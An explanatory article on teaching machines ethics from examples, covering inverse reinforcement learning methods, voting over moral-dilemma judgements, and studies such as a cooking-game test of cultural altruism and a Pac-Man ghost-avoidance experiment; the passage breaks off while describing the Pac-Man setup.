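# Learning Ethics from Examples: Inverse Reinforcement Learning, Votes on Moral Dilemmas, and Whether Learned Reward Functions Capture Human Judgement

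## What does it mean to learn ethics from examples?

Machine ethics studies how autonomous systems can behave ethically towards people and one another. One way to give a machine a moral standard is to write it down as a list of rules or a formula for scoring outcomes. Another is to supply examples and use a learning algorithm to infer the standard behind them. Researchers who use examples have mostly taken one of two approaches. The first, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), infers a reward function that would explain what people do. A reward function is a rule that gives each situation or action a number. In the second approach, researchers ask people to choose between the outcomes of moral dilemmas, fit a model to each person's choices, and combine the models' predictions by voting.

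Suppose a robot delivers parcels, meals and medicine in an apartment building at all hours. The corridor past the bedrooms takes four minutes. The route by the service lift takes seven, and nobody sleeps near it. Sometimes the robot should take the slower route to avoid waking people, and the hard part is deciding when.

Strictly applying a rule sometimes gives an unacceptable result, and sometimes gives no result because nobody foresaw the circumstances, as Greene, Rossi and colleagues (2016) explain in *Embedding Ethical Principles in Collective Decision Support Systems*. Suppose a programmer first tries closing the corridor to the robot between ten at night and seven in the morning. An inhaler that somebody needs at three in the morning then arrives three minutes late, and the rule does not cover the nurse in flat 12, who works nights and is asleep at two in the afternoon. Greene and colleagues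 recall that Aristotle's remedy was a virtuous judge who would correct the law case by case, but the robot has no such judge on board.

If the timetable is replaced with the principle behind it, "don't wake people", the robot still has to work out which actions would wake someone. Greene and colleagues point out that a rule like "don't lie" contains no description of machine movements, so the machine has to recognise which acts count as lying. Likewise, the robot has to know how loud its wheels are on the far side of a door. Jain, Veerapaneni and Bisk (2024), in *ANAVI*, train a robot to estimate from images of a building's interior how loud its actions will be at a listener's location, which depends on the shape of the rooms and what they are made of. Even a perfect estimate of loudness would not settle how many minutes of delay the robot should accept to avoid waking one person. *Learning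 from humans*, a 2018 explainer in The Gradient, uses driving as its example. A hand-written score would need an exhaustive list of behaviours and a weight for each, so somebody would have to decide exactly how much more pedestrians matter than stop signs. Hardly anyone has such a number in mind, but most people could show what they would do or say which of two outcomes is worse.

### From reward to behaviour, and back

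Reinforcement learning is the standard way to train a machine by reward. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) describes its parts. A state describes the situation at one moment, such as where the robot is, what it is carrying, what time it is and who is asleep. An action is something the robot can do next, such as turning left or calling the lift. The environment then moves to a new state, often with some randomness. At each step the agent (whatever is acting) receives a reward, a single number that the reward function assigns to each state and action. A policy is the rule that determines what the agent does in each state. It can be as simple as a lookup table, and it can give probabilities to several actions.

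What the agent tries to make large is the total over time. If the rewards at successive steps are r₀, r₁, r₂ and so on, the quantity to maximise is the expected value of

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where γ, the discount factor, lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 three steps away counts for 7.29 now. With γ = 0 the agent ignores everything but the next reward, and no robot trained that way would ever make a detour for the sake of what lies at the end of it.

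In an example with invented numbers, the reward function for the apartment building subtracts 1 point for every minute of travel and w points for every person the robot wakes, with no discounting. If the robot wakes one person every two trips on average when it takes the corridor, the corridor scores an average of −4 − 0.5w and the lift scores −7. The lift is the better route whenever w is above 6. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer first sets w, then the algorithm tries out routes and produces a policy.

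IRL instead infers the reward function from behaviour. We record a human night porter who takes the lift on every trip, assume that the porter is choosing the best route by their own standards, and work out which reward functions would make that route the best one. In this toy case, any reward function with w above 6 would.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, gave a household example in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015). A robot watches its owner get out of bed, grind some brown things in a noisy machine, do something complicated with steam and milk, and then seem happy. The robot should learn from this that having coffee is part of what the person values in the morning. In an essay for the website Edge, Russell adds that the robot learns about its owner's values and acts on that knowledge without coming to want coffee itself, just as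 the delivery robot can respect sleep without needing it.

Kasenberg (2017), in *AI Ethics*, gives two reasons to learn a reward function instead of copying the porter directly. The robot will not have seen a demonstration for every situation, and it may be unable to perform the same actions, since the porter has legs and the robot has wheels. A reward function can rank routes the porter never took. Ng and Russell, whose 2000 paper founded much of this work, called the reward function "the most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task" (quoted in The Gradient).

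### What people do and what people say

When the porter walks a route, the recorded sequence of situations and actions is one kind of moral example, called a demonstration. If the porter says whether it is worse to deliver a parcel three minutes late or to wake one person, that answer is a moral judgement, which is a stated view that something is right, wrong, better or worse. IRL learns from demonstrations, while the voting work learns from judgements, mostly pairwise comparisons, in which one person makes one choice between two alternatives.

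Demonstrations are useful evidence because they show what people will give up to act well. The porter spends three extra minutes on every trip, whereas a person answering a questionnaire can claim to be considerate without giving up anything. But people's actions also reflect motives that have nothing to do with morality, and the porter may avoid the corridor only because the trolley snags on its carpet. People also do things they think are wrong. Berberich and Diepold (2018), in *The Virtuous Machine*, propose that machines imitate moral exemplars, which helps with this last problem, but someone must make a moral judgement about who the exemplars are before learning can start.

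People can judge situations for which no demonstrations are available. For example, there is no archive of drivers deliberately choosing whom to hit after their brakes have failed. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues, 2018) drew on answers from 1.3 million visitors to Moral Machine, an MIT website where people choose whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes have failed.

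The two kinds of example sometimes overlap. In his Edge essay, Russell counts as data both human actions and people's recorded attitudes towards those actions, and in the Quanta interview he mentions who wins medals, who goes to jail, and why. A jail sentence is both an action by a court and a judgement of someone else's action. Recent work sometimes uses both kinds deliberately. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026) combines demonstrations with pairwise comparisons to learn what a value means in a given setting and how much weight each agent gives it. The paper tests the method in simulations of firefighting and of route choice on a road network inspired by Shanghai's.

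### Where the two lines came from

The worry behind both methods predates them. In 1960, Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, warned that anyone who starts a machine too fast to interrupt had better be quite sure its purpose is the one they really want (quoted in Berberich and Diepold).

IRL began with more modest aims. Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, posed the problem. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then gave three algorithms for it and named two uses: acquiring a skill from an expert, and finding out what reward function a natural system is maximising. Neither has much to do with ethics. They also found that a large set of reward functions can make the same behaviour optimal, which has remained a difficulty for the method. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse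 Reinforcement Learning*, showed that a learner can perform well despite this ambiguity. Their algorithm may never recover the expert's reward function, but the policy it produces does nearly as well as the expert when judged by that unknown function. This is enough for flying a helicopter, one of the early applications, but less satisfactory when the goal is to learn the reward function itself.

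In the mid-2010s, researchers began to consider IRL as a way to teach machines human values. In the Quanta interview, Russell suggested it as one way a machine might learn them, but only "to the extent that our values are revealed in our behavior". The Edge essay says that this extent may be limited because people are inconsistent, irrational and weak-willed. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) recast the problem as a two-player game with a human and a robot. Both are scored by the human's reward function, but the robot does not initially know it.

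Researchers were slow to apply IRL to ethics. For *Reinforcement Learning and Machine ethics*, Vishwanath, Dennis and Slavkovik (2024) searched for work published before January 2024 and got 605 hits. They placed seven papers under IRL and its variants. One was about a robot chef learning to cook meals its owner would like, which they thought had more to do with preferences than with ethics.

The voting idea came from social choice theory, which studies procedures for turning many people's rankings into one collective decision. Greene and colleagues suggested borrowing from it, but noted that an election usually has many voters and a few candidates, while a machine may face an enormous number of options, each a combination of features (measured properties such as the number of people harmed). Nobody can rank all of those in advance, so something has to stand in for the voter when a new case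 comes up. In *Moral Decision Making Frameworks for Artificial Intelligence*, Conitzer, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues (2017) suggested having models of many people's moral values vote on the options at hand. They mentioned this only in a parenthesis, along with the alternative of using only the values that everyone shares. Noothigattu and colleagues built such a voting system within a year or so and credited both papers as forerunners.

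### Four things "capturing" could mean

To say that a learned reward function captures human ethical judgement is to make one of at least four claims. For the delivery robot they come out like this:

1. It predicts what the same people will choose in further cases of the same sort, such as the porter's route next Tuesday.
2. It gives the choices those people would make somewhere new, such as a hospital ward.
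3. It agrees with what they would endorse on reflection, once they had the facts and had noticed their own inconsistencies.
4. It is morally right. The robot goes the slow way when it ought to, and not otherwise.

Predicting the porter's choices is a weak test of a reward function, because one with w = 7 and one with w = 700 both predict every recorded trip. They can still disagree in a new building. Suppose the quiet route there takes forty minutes longer, but the chance of waking someone is the same. With w = 7, the expected penalty for the noisy route is 3.5 points, so the robot goes past the bedrooms. With w = 700, the penalty is 350 points, so it takes the detour. At least one of these reward functions misrepresents the porter, but we can't tell which from the recordings.

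More data of the same sort would not necessarily help. In the apartment building, people who wake up also complain, so a reward function that penalises complaints fits the porter's behaviour as well as one that penalises waking people. On a ward full of patients too ill to complain, only the second would penalise waking them. Kasenberg identifies a more basic obstacle, which is that a reward function takes states as its input, and states in a new environment may represent entirely different facts. Scores for corridors and service lifts do not apply to a ward until somebody works out how the ward's states correspond to the building's.

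A model could accurately predict people's moral judgements in every new setting and still reproduce habits they would disown. Conitzer and colleagues raise the example of framing, where the wording of a dilemma, or even the order in which a series of dilemmas appears, shifts people's answers in consistent ways. A model has to reproduce this shift to predict those answers, but may have to leave it out to make coherent judgements. On reflection, most people would presumably reject the influence of mere wording. If so, the model that better predicts their answers in these cases is a worse guide to their considered views.

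Reflection also has limits. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. The residents of the building might talk the matter through for weeks and sincerely conclude that the cleaners asleep in the basement don't count. Conitzer and colleagues are more hopeful about learning, and suggest that combining many people's views may produce a system morally better than any individual, because idiosyncratic mistakes cancel out.

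The arithmetic partly supports Conitzer and colleagues. Suppose each person's judgement is the right answer plus an error everybody shares and a personal error. If the personal errors are independent and average out to zero, taking the mean over n people shrinks their typical contribution in proportion to 1/√n. The shared error stays the same size however large n gets. Indifference to the cleaners would be a shared error. Conitzer and colleagues also observe, correctly, that a learning algorithm's answers may differ from some of the human labels in its training data, but those answers are not necessarily corrections.

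Some philosophers hold that what is right is simply whatever people would endorse after ideal reflection, which makes the last two claims equivalent. In practice the claims remain separate, because researchers can't find out what people would endorse after ideal reflection, only what they endorse after perhaps another ten minutes' thought.

A reward function's failure to predict behaviour also doesn't settle whether it is morally right, because a morally right one would mispredict the porter on every night that the porter did wrong.

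The four claims also differ in how researchers can check them. They can quickly test a model's predictions on comparisons held back from training. Checking a new setting requires fresh data from that setting, and checking what people would judge on reflection requires going back to them and giving them reasons to reconsider. There is no agreed standard for checking moral rightness. Noothigattu and colleagues say that ethicists' failure to settle on one after centuries of argument is the main obstacle to automating ethical decisions, so they turned to the public's opinions instead.

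## How does inverse reinforcement learning turn behaviour into a reward function?

From the night porter's trips, we could infer that w, the points lost for each person the robot wakes, is above 6, but not whether it is 7 or 700. Even that inference assumed that the porter never made a mistake. If the porter mistakenly takes the corridor just once, and we still assume that every trip was the best one available, we have to conclude that both routes are equally good and w is exactly 6. An IRL algorithm therefore needs a way to choose among the reward functions that fit the behaviour, and a way to account for mistakes.

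The starting point is a reinforcement learning problem with the reward left blank. The learner knows the rest of the problem, including how likely each action is to lead from one state to another, and has a set of demonstrations. The space of possible reward functions is enormous, so the classic methods assume a particular form:

R(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

Each φ is a feature of the state s that the designer chose in advance, such as the number of people who wake up, and each w is a weight that inverse reinforcement learning has to find.

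### Matching the demonstrator's averages

Abbeel and Ng observed that under this assumption a policy's expected total reward depends on only k numbers, one for each feature. Each number is the feature's total over a trip, with later steps discounted, averaged over many trips. The list of these numbers, μ, is the policy's feature expectations, and the policy's expected total reward is w₁μ₁ + … + wₖμₖ. A robot with the same feature expectations as the porter therefore earns the same expected reward, whatever the weights are. If the two lists are within a distance ε of each other, the expected rewards differ by at most ε, provided the weights' absolute values add up to no more than 1.

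The algorithm closes the gap in rounds:

1. Start with an arbitrary policy and compute its feature expectations.
2. Find the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy so far by the widest margin.
3. If that margin is below ε, stop.
4. Otherwise, use ordinary reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights, add it to the collection, and return to step 2.

The procedure ends with a collection of policies. The designer can inspect them and pick one, or have the robot choose one at random at the start of each trip, with probabilities that reproduce the demonstrator's averages.

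Such a mixture can match the demonstrator's averages without ever doing what the demonstrator does. Suppose the porter always takes a middle route that lasts 5.5 minutes and wakes someone on one trip in four. The corridor takes 4 minutes and wakes someone on half of trips, while the lift takes 7 minutes and wakes nobody. A robot that tosses a coin to choose between the corridor and the lift has the same averages as the porter but never takes the middle route.

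Feature matching assumes only that the demonstrator is trying to maximise some weighted sum of the listed features. The demonstrator may make mistakes, and the aim may be a bad one. In a driving simulator, one of the two researchers drove for two minutes in each of five styles, including one where the goal was to hit as many other cars as possible, and the algorithm reproduced all five. The weight on collisions was −0.077 for the careful style and +0.234 for the destructive one. These signs fit the aims of the two styles, although the algorithm is not guaranteed to recover the true weights.

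### Paths and probabilities

Two ambiguities remain after feature matching. Many sets of weights explain the same policy (if all the weights are zero, every policy is optimal), and many policies share the same averages. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, dealt with them using the principle of maximum entropy. Among all the probability distributions that fit the data, this principle selects the most spread-out one, because any other would add a preference that the data do not support. If the distribution covers whole paths, and its average features have to match those in the demonstrations, the result is

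P(path) = exp(total reward of the path) / Z

where Z adds up the same exponential over every possible path, so that the probabilities sum to 1. Paths with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra point of reward makes a path about 2.72 times as likely.

In this model, the demonstrator usually chooses well and makes mistakes that lose a little reward more often than mistakes that lose a lot. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the method treats departures from the best action as random errors, so any demonstration has some probability. The porter's one lapse therefore no longer forces w to be 6.

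Here is an example with invented numbers. In each of two buildings, people can walk straight past a sleeper, who then wakes up, or make a detour. In the first building the detour is 2 extra steps and 90% of people take it. In the second it is 4 extra steps and 50% take it. When we divide the probability of the detour by the probability of the direct way, Z cancels, and the logarithm of the odds is the difference in reward:

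(cost of waking) − 2(cost of a step) = ln 9 = 2.20

(cost of waking) − 4(cost of a step) = ln 1 = 0

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives 2(penalty for a step) = 2.20. The penalty is therefore 1.10 for a step and 4.39 for waking someone, which is as much as for four steps.

Recordings from the first building alone could not have determined both penalties. Penalties of 0.1 for a step and 2.40 for waking someone predict the 90% seen there, but so do penalties of 2 and 6.20. In the second building, the first pair predicts that 88% of people will make the detour, and the second pair predicts 14%. Ten thousand more recordings from the first building would make the 90% more precise but would not help to choose between the pairs.

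Even with both buildings, the costs reflect how consistently people act as well as how much they care. If everyone were more distracted and chose more erratically, both costs would shrink by the same factor, and only the ratio of four steps to one sleeper would stay the same. For a similar reason, *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of IRL for travel behaviour, warns against reading the raw size of a learned reward as an economic value. The 90% figure is also ambiguous, because it could come from ten people who are each inconsiderate on one trip in ten, or from nine who are always considerate and one who never is.

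### When a feature is missing

Now suppose that the detour in the second building passes a coffee machine, and that people value this at 1 point. The second equation then needs an extra 1 on its left-hand side. Solving the corrected pair gives 1.60 for a step and 5.39 for waking someone, so waking someone is really as bad as 3.4 steps. A learner with no feature for coffee would still report 4 steps, and it would fit the data perfectly, because two unknown values can fit any two percentages.

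A third building, with a 3-step detour with no coffee, could expose the error. The fitted costs predict that 75% of people will take the detour, but only 65% would. This discrepancy would show that something was missing, but not what. To learn a weight for coffee, the learner needs a feature that records coffee.

The learned reward function also can't account for moral considerations that its features leave out. If the features record that somebody woke up, but not that it was the nurse from flat 12 who had just come off a night shift, the function assigns the same penalty to waking anybody. Abbeel and Ng show that the loss in performance is at most proportional to the largest part of the reward that the features miss in any state. This bound is small if the designer left out something trivial, but it allows a large loss if the omission is as important as the nurse's night shift.

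### Adjusting the weights

Two equations are enough for two buildings. A road network has far too many paths to write out, so the algorithm starts from a guess and improves it. For each feature, the direction of improvement is

(average amount in the demonstrations) − (average amount under the current model)

This is the gradient of the log-likelihood, the direction in which changing the weights raises the probability of the demonstrations fastest. The second average comes from how often the current policy visits each state. Ziebart and colleagues calculate these visits without listing every path. They work backwards from the possible end points to get the probability of each action in each state, then forwards from the start to get the expected number of visits.

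In the sleeper example, suppose both weights start at zero, so the model sends half the people each way in both buildings. In the first building, people wake the sleeper on 10% of trips and the model does so on 50%. The difference is −0.4, so the reward for waking someone goes down. People there also average 1.8 extra steps against the model's 1.0, so the reward for a step goes up, as if people enjoyed walking. In the second building, the model already matches people's behaviour. If each update adds a tenth of the difference to each weight, then after the first update the model sends 59% of people on the long detour in the second building, compared with the 50% who take it. That difference starts to push the reward for a step back down. With small enough updates, the weights settle where both averages match, at −1.10 for a step and −4.39 for waking someone.

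Ziebart and colleagues tried the method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS records covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. The map had over 300,000 road segments, and the model described each route with 22 features covering types of road and turn. The researchers trained the model on a fifth of the usable trips and had it predict the routes of the other 7,403 from their start and destination. On average, its most likely route shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, compared with 72.4% for a rule that picks the fastest route. The gain is modest, given that the rule learns nothing from drivers, though the model also gives a penalty in seconds for each kind of turn. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* reports that later industrial work runs on road graphs with hundreds of millions of states.

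The path formula goes wrong when actions have uncertain outcomes. Suppose walking past the sleeper wakes them only half the time. The average penalty is half of 4.39, or 2.20. The 2008 method averages the exponentials instead, giving −ln(½ + ½e^(−4.39)), or only 0.68, which greatly understates the penalty. Gleave and Toyer show that this biases the learned behaviour towards risk. Ziebart also developed the remedy, maximum *causal* entropy, which spreads probability across the agent's possible actions at each moment, given only what the agent could know by then, and leaves the probabilities of outcomes unchanged. This is now the usual form of the method. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to very large populations of interacting agents.

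### Keeping every candidate

Bayesian IRL does not choose a single set of weights. In 2007, Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argued that a typical problem contains too little information to justify only one answer. Their method starts with a prior, which is a probability for each reward function before any demonstrations come in. A designer who expects most states to be unimportant can choose a prior that favours rewards near zero. Each observed action then makes some reward functions more probable and others less, using the rule

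P(action a in state s, given R) ∝ exp(α Q*(s, a, R))

Here Q* is the total reward the demonstrator could expect from taking action a now and acting perfectly afterwards. The number α is how confident we are that the demonstrator chooses good actions. At α = 0 the demonstrator acts at random, so the data carry no information about the reward. The demonstrator makes almost no mistakes when α is very large.

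With α set to 1, data from the first building spread the probability along a line of pairs where the penalty for waking equals 2.20 plus twice the penalty for a step. The prior determines which part of the line is more plausible. Data from the second building then concentrate the probability around a penalty of 1.10 for a step and 4.39 for waking.

The robot still has to choose a policy, and Ramachandran and Amir prove that the one with the smallest expected loss is the policy that is optimal for the *average* reward function. Suppose the delivery robot in the earlier building, where the quiet route is forty minutes longer, gives equal probability to w = 7 and w = 700. The average w is 353.5, so an even chance of waking someone carries an expected penalty of about 177 points, and the robot takes the quiet route. The larger value dominates the average, which here makes the robot cautious.

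Ramachandran and Amir assume that the demonstrator is pursuing reward rather than experimenting, and follows a fixed policy that does not depend on what happened earlier. People often break the second assumption for moral reasons. A porter who woke the residents of flat 3 last night may take a longer route tonight to make up for it. Unless the state records last night's disturbance, the model treats the detour as noise.

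The Bayesian model also assigns probabilities to actions, whereas the 2008 maximum entropy model assigns them to whole paths. Ziebart and colleagues give the example of three equally good routes, two of which share their first stretch. The action-based model gives the separate route 50% and the other two 25% each, while the path-based model gives each route a third. They count this against the Bayesian model because a path's probability depends on where the routes fork. The difference mattered little on the taxi data, where the action-based model's most likely routes overlapped with the drivers' by 77.3%.

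Computation has been the larger obstacle. In 2022 Gleave and Toyer wrote that Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments. *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) has since extended this kind of sampling to continuous spaces and reduced the computation needed at each step.

### Replacing the weighted sum

A weighted sum cannot express some ordinary moral judgements. Waking people is bad, but waking them when the building is on fire is good, and a fixed weight of −4.39 applies in both cases. The designer could add "woke someone during a fire" as a feature, but only if they anticipated that situation.

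Wulfmeier, Ondrúška and Posner (2015), in *Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replaced the sum with a neural network that computes a state's reward from its features. The training signal hardly changes. For each state, the algorithm subtracts the current policy's expected visits from the demonstrators' visits. If people pass the bedroom door on 10% of trips and the policy does so on 50%, the reward at the door should fall. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for training neural networks, then computes how each weight should change to lower that reward.

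Their hardest test was a grid of red and blue cells. The reward was positive where exactly four of the nine cells in a 3×3 block were blue, negative where exactly five were, and zero everywhere else. No weighted sum of the nine colours can produce this pattern. Although 30% of the demonstrators' actions were random, the network reconstructed the rewards accurately and did well on new grids, while the linear version failed. But on an easier benchmark, the network needed more demonstrations to catch up with an older nonlinear method, which had a good model after a few.

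With wider filters, the network also learned its own spatial features from a raw map of the grid. This reduces the designer's work, but the network can still miss relevant considerations because it can only combine information in its input. *Culturally-attuned AI* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2025) applied the deep method to altruism in a cooking game, using features chosen by hand.

### What a reward function adds to copying

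The simpler alternative is behaviour cloning, which learns directly which action people take in each state. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of learning to turn right at a particular intersection. Cloning the people in the two buildings gives 90% and 50%, but no prediction for a third building. The learned costs give one, even though nobody demonstrated that case. If the direct way wakes two sleepers and the detour is 4 steps, the difference in reward is 2 × 4.39 − 4 × 1.10, or about 4.39, which predicts that roughly 99% of people will make the detour. This assumes that waking two people is exactly twice as bad as waking one, which follows from the weighted sum rather than from any observation.

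IRL did much better than copying the expert in early comparisons. In Abbeel and Ng's grid experiments, it needed far fewer demonstrations than a program that copied the expert in familiar states and acted at random elsewhere. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) finds that this kind of copying can produce meaningless behaviour in a new environment. But acting at random in unfamiliar states is a weak baseline, and better-designed copying methods outperform it.

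Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, ran a more demanding comparison. They generated small artificial environments that shared one reward function but differed in where actions led. Each method learned from 100 demonstrations and was then tested in 1,000 new environments. The table gives the largest shortfall from the best possible performance, multiplied by 100, so lower is better. Environments in the "evenly varied" training sets all differed from one another to a similar degree, while in the "unevenly varied" sets some were much more unusual than others.

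| Method | Evenly varied | Unevenly varied |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| IRL, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copying, many environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |
| IRL, many environments in rotation | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| IRL, choosing the most informative environments | 2.86 | 12.63 |

With demonstrations from only one environment, IRL transferred slightly worse than plain copying. This is the one-building problem again, because some parts of the reward have no effect on behaviour in that environment, and more data from it cannot reveal them. In the evenly varied sets, most of the improvement came from seeing many environments, and copying benefited almost as much as IRL. IRL's clear advantage was in the unevenly varied sets, where choosing which environment to ask about next also helped.

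Environments where the demonstrator could not succeed were sometimes the most informative. In a separate test with mazes, the algorithm often chose mazes whose goals were out of reach. The demonstrator wandered evenly around them, which revealed that no ordinary square was better than another. A building with no sleepers would be similarly useful, because people's choice between a short and a long corridor would isolate the penalty for each step.

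These demonstrators were simulations that followed the assumed model exactly, with a known level of noise. Real people also have local habits. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* stresses that a reward transfers only if it captures a stable preference rather than something specific to one city, such as its congestion. When the sleeper calculation combined the two equations, it likewise assumed that people in both buildings mind waking someone equally. If the first building is a hospital and the second a student residence, the estimates of 1.10 and 4.39 may be wrong for both.

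## What happened when the method was applied to moral behaviour?

Most experiments with IRL on moral behaviour have used simulated demonstrators, like those in Villin and colleagues' comparison. The fullest test on real people is the cooking-game study that Oliveira and colleagues published in December 2025. They asked whether a machine could learn a group's habits of helping by watching the group, as a child does, and then apply them in a new setting.

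### A cooking game with real players

The game is a simplified version of Overcooked, a commercial video game about running a kitchen. Two chefs work side by side in separate kitchens. To make a soup, a chef carries three onions to a pot, collects the soup in a bowl and delivers it for 10 points. A round lasts 60 seconds. The chef on the left has onions close to the stove, while the chef on the right must walk much further for them. The left chef can put an onion on a shared counter for the other to use, but this takes time the left chef could have spent making another soup.

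The researchers recruited 300 adults in the United States, 190 who identified as White and 110 who identified as Latino. They expected the Latino participants to share more, because earlier research describes Latino culture in the US as more collectivist. Everyone played on the left in the first and third rounds and on the right in the second. The other chef was always a computer program, although participants did not know this. When the program played on the right, it called for help each time it passed the counter empty-handed.

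In the first round, Latino participants gave away an average of 0.24 onions for each soup they delivered, and White participants gave away 0.14. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance (p < 0.001), but sharing varied much more within each group than between the two. The standard deviations were 0.28 and 0.21, both more than twice the gap of 0.10. *Culturally-Attuned Moral Machines* (Oliveira, Li and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports in a footnote that gender, age, race and political orientation together explain only 8% of the variance in sharing.

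In the second round, half the participants played beside a program that left onions for them, and the other half beside one that never did. Those who received help roughly doubled their sharing between the first and third rounds, while the others shared about as much as before. By the third round, the difference between Latino and White participants was no longer statistically significant. One minute with a helpful partner changed people's sharing by a factor at least as large as the 1.7 that had separated those two ethnic groups, so it is hard to treat sharing in the first round as a measure of a settled cultural value.

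### From recordings to rewards

Oliveira and colleagues trained their IRL models on the first round only. They cut the recordings into short traces, each starting when a player picked up an onion and ending when the player dropped it in their own pot or on the shared counter, and removed the moments when the player stood still. This left 2,958 traces, or about ten per person, of which 476 (16%) ended with the player giving the onion away. They trained one reward function on the Latino participants' traces and one on the White participants'. For comparison, they trained two more, one on only the sharing traces and one on only the non-sharing traces.

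The reward function receives each moment of the game as a list of 18 numbers:

- Six give the chef's position relative to the onion store, the stove and the shared counter.
- Four give the direction the chef is facing.
- Four mark how far along the shortest path to the stove the chef is while carrying an onion.
- Four record whether there is an onion on the counter, whether there are onions in the pot, whether the chef is holding an onion, and whether the other chef is holding one.

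The researchers chose these features by hand and adjusted them based on the training results. They used deep maximum entropy IRL to train a small neural network to turn the 18 numbers into a reward.

Both groups' reward functions put a high value on onions in the pot, which is how players score. The Latino group's function gave more reward than the White group's for an onion on the counter and for the other chef holding an onion. To summarise the difference, the researchers divided the average reward per step in sharing traces by the average reward per step in cooking traces. This "sharing ratio" was lowest for the function trained on non-sharing traces, followed by the White group's function, the Latino group's function and the function trained on sharing traces.

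The algorithm recovered from noisy human play the same order that the researchers had already found by counting onions. They acknowledge that a program that simply copied each group's actions would also have produced one agent per group that behaved like its average member. The supposed advantage of a reward function is that it also works in new situations.

### New kitchens, then money

The researchers first rearranged the kitchen in six ways. Giving an onion away took fewer steps than cooking with it in three of the new layouts, about as many in one, and more in two. With no further training, the Latino function had a higher sharing ratio than the White function in all six. These kitchens belonged to the same game and used the same 18 features, so the result shows only that the difference between the functions persists when the layout changes. Nobody from either group played in the new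 kitchens, so we don't know whether the groups themselves would still differ there.

The harder test, called "keep or donate", replaced onions with money. An agent starts with 5 units and a poorer agent starts with 2. At each of 100 steps, both pay expenses of 1 unit, or sometimes 2. Every 6, 8 or 10 steps, the agent earns 5, 10 or 15 units and the poorer one earns 2. At each step, the agent can only keep its money or donate 1 unit. On average it earns 1.25 units per step and spends 1.2, while the poorer agent earns 0.25 and spends 1.2. The agent therefore has very little to spare and can't keep them both solvent for long.

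The reward function for this task has two features taken from the kitchen. The agent gets 1 point for each step in which it has money, and 0.27 points with the Latino weights or 0.08 with the White weights for each step in which the other agent has money. It also loses 1 point when its own balance reaches zero. Leaving that penalty aside, one step in which the agent has money is worth just under four steps in which the other agent does with the Latino weights, and 12.5 with the White weights.

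After ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent with the Latino weights donated more often. Both agents tended to donate when they had plenty and the other had run out. The agent with the Latino weights still donated more often when the researchers varied the length of the task and the size of the expenses, but this follows almost directly from the weights, because an agent that gets more reward when someone else has money will usually give more away. There are several reasons to doubt that 0.27 and 0.08 describe anything about these people outside the kitchen.

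Oliveira and colleagues linked onions to money by hand. They treated "other agent has onion" as the other agent having money, and "onions in pot" as having money oneself. The kitchen features also include "agent has onion", which looks like a closer match for having money oneself, and using it could have changed the balance between the two weights. Kasenberg's warning about moving a reward function to a new environment applies here.

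No people played the donation task. The researchers propose testing this in future, and say that if people's choices did not match the agents', the agents would be culturally misaligned. They mention a study in which Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when it was framed in terms of a local gift-giving tradition. If framing can change how people play a single game, switching from onions to money could easily change their behaviour too.

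Women made up 78% of the White participants but only 52% of the Latino participants, and the researchers found that gender and political leaning also influenced behaviour in the game. Since they trained each function on everyone in the group, some of the gap between 0.08 and 0.27 may reflect differences other than ethnicity.

Finally, participants who shared gave up points but no money. Those recruited through Prolific, about two-thirds of the total, received $2 for around ten minutes, however many soups they delivered. Oliveira and colleagues suggest that having no money at stake may have exaggerated the difference between the groups.

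The study is good evidence that IRL can extract a modest average difference in helpfulness from real behaviour. It does not yet show that the extracted numbers predict what the same people would do elsewhere. The published title is also more modest than the 2023 version's, with "altruistic cultural values" in place of "moral machines".

### Pac-Man and the ghosts

Earlier experiments used demonstrators that the researchers had built themselves. In the arcade game Pac-Man, the player eats dots in a maze while avoiding ghosts, and special capsules briefly allow Pac-Man to eat the ghosts for bonus points. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning through Policy Orchestration*, declared eating ghosts to be undesirable and tested whether an agent could learn this from examples. (The first author also led the voting paper based on Moral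 Machine.)

In their version, a dot is worth 10 points, a ghost 200 and a win 500. Losing subtracts 500 points and every step subtracts 1. The score can be at most 2,170, or 1,370 if the player eats no ghosts.

The researchers would have preferred human demonstrations but generated synthetic ones. They trained a policy on the usual scoring plus a penalty of 1,000 points for eating a ghost, and made 3% of its moves random to imitate human error. They gave IRL 100 demonstrations from this policy and four features: the number of dots eaten, the number of ghosts eaten, whether Pac-Man won and whether Pac-Man lost. These features cover everything that determines the score except the cost of each step.

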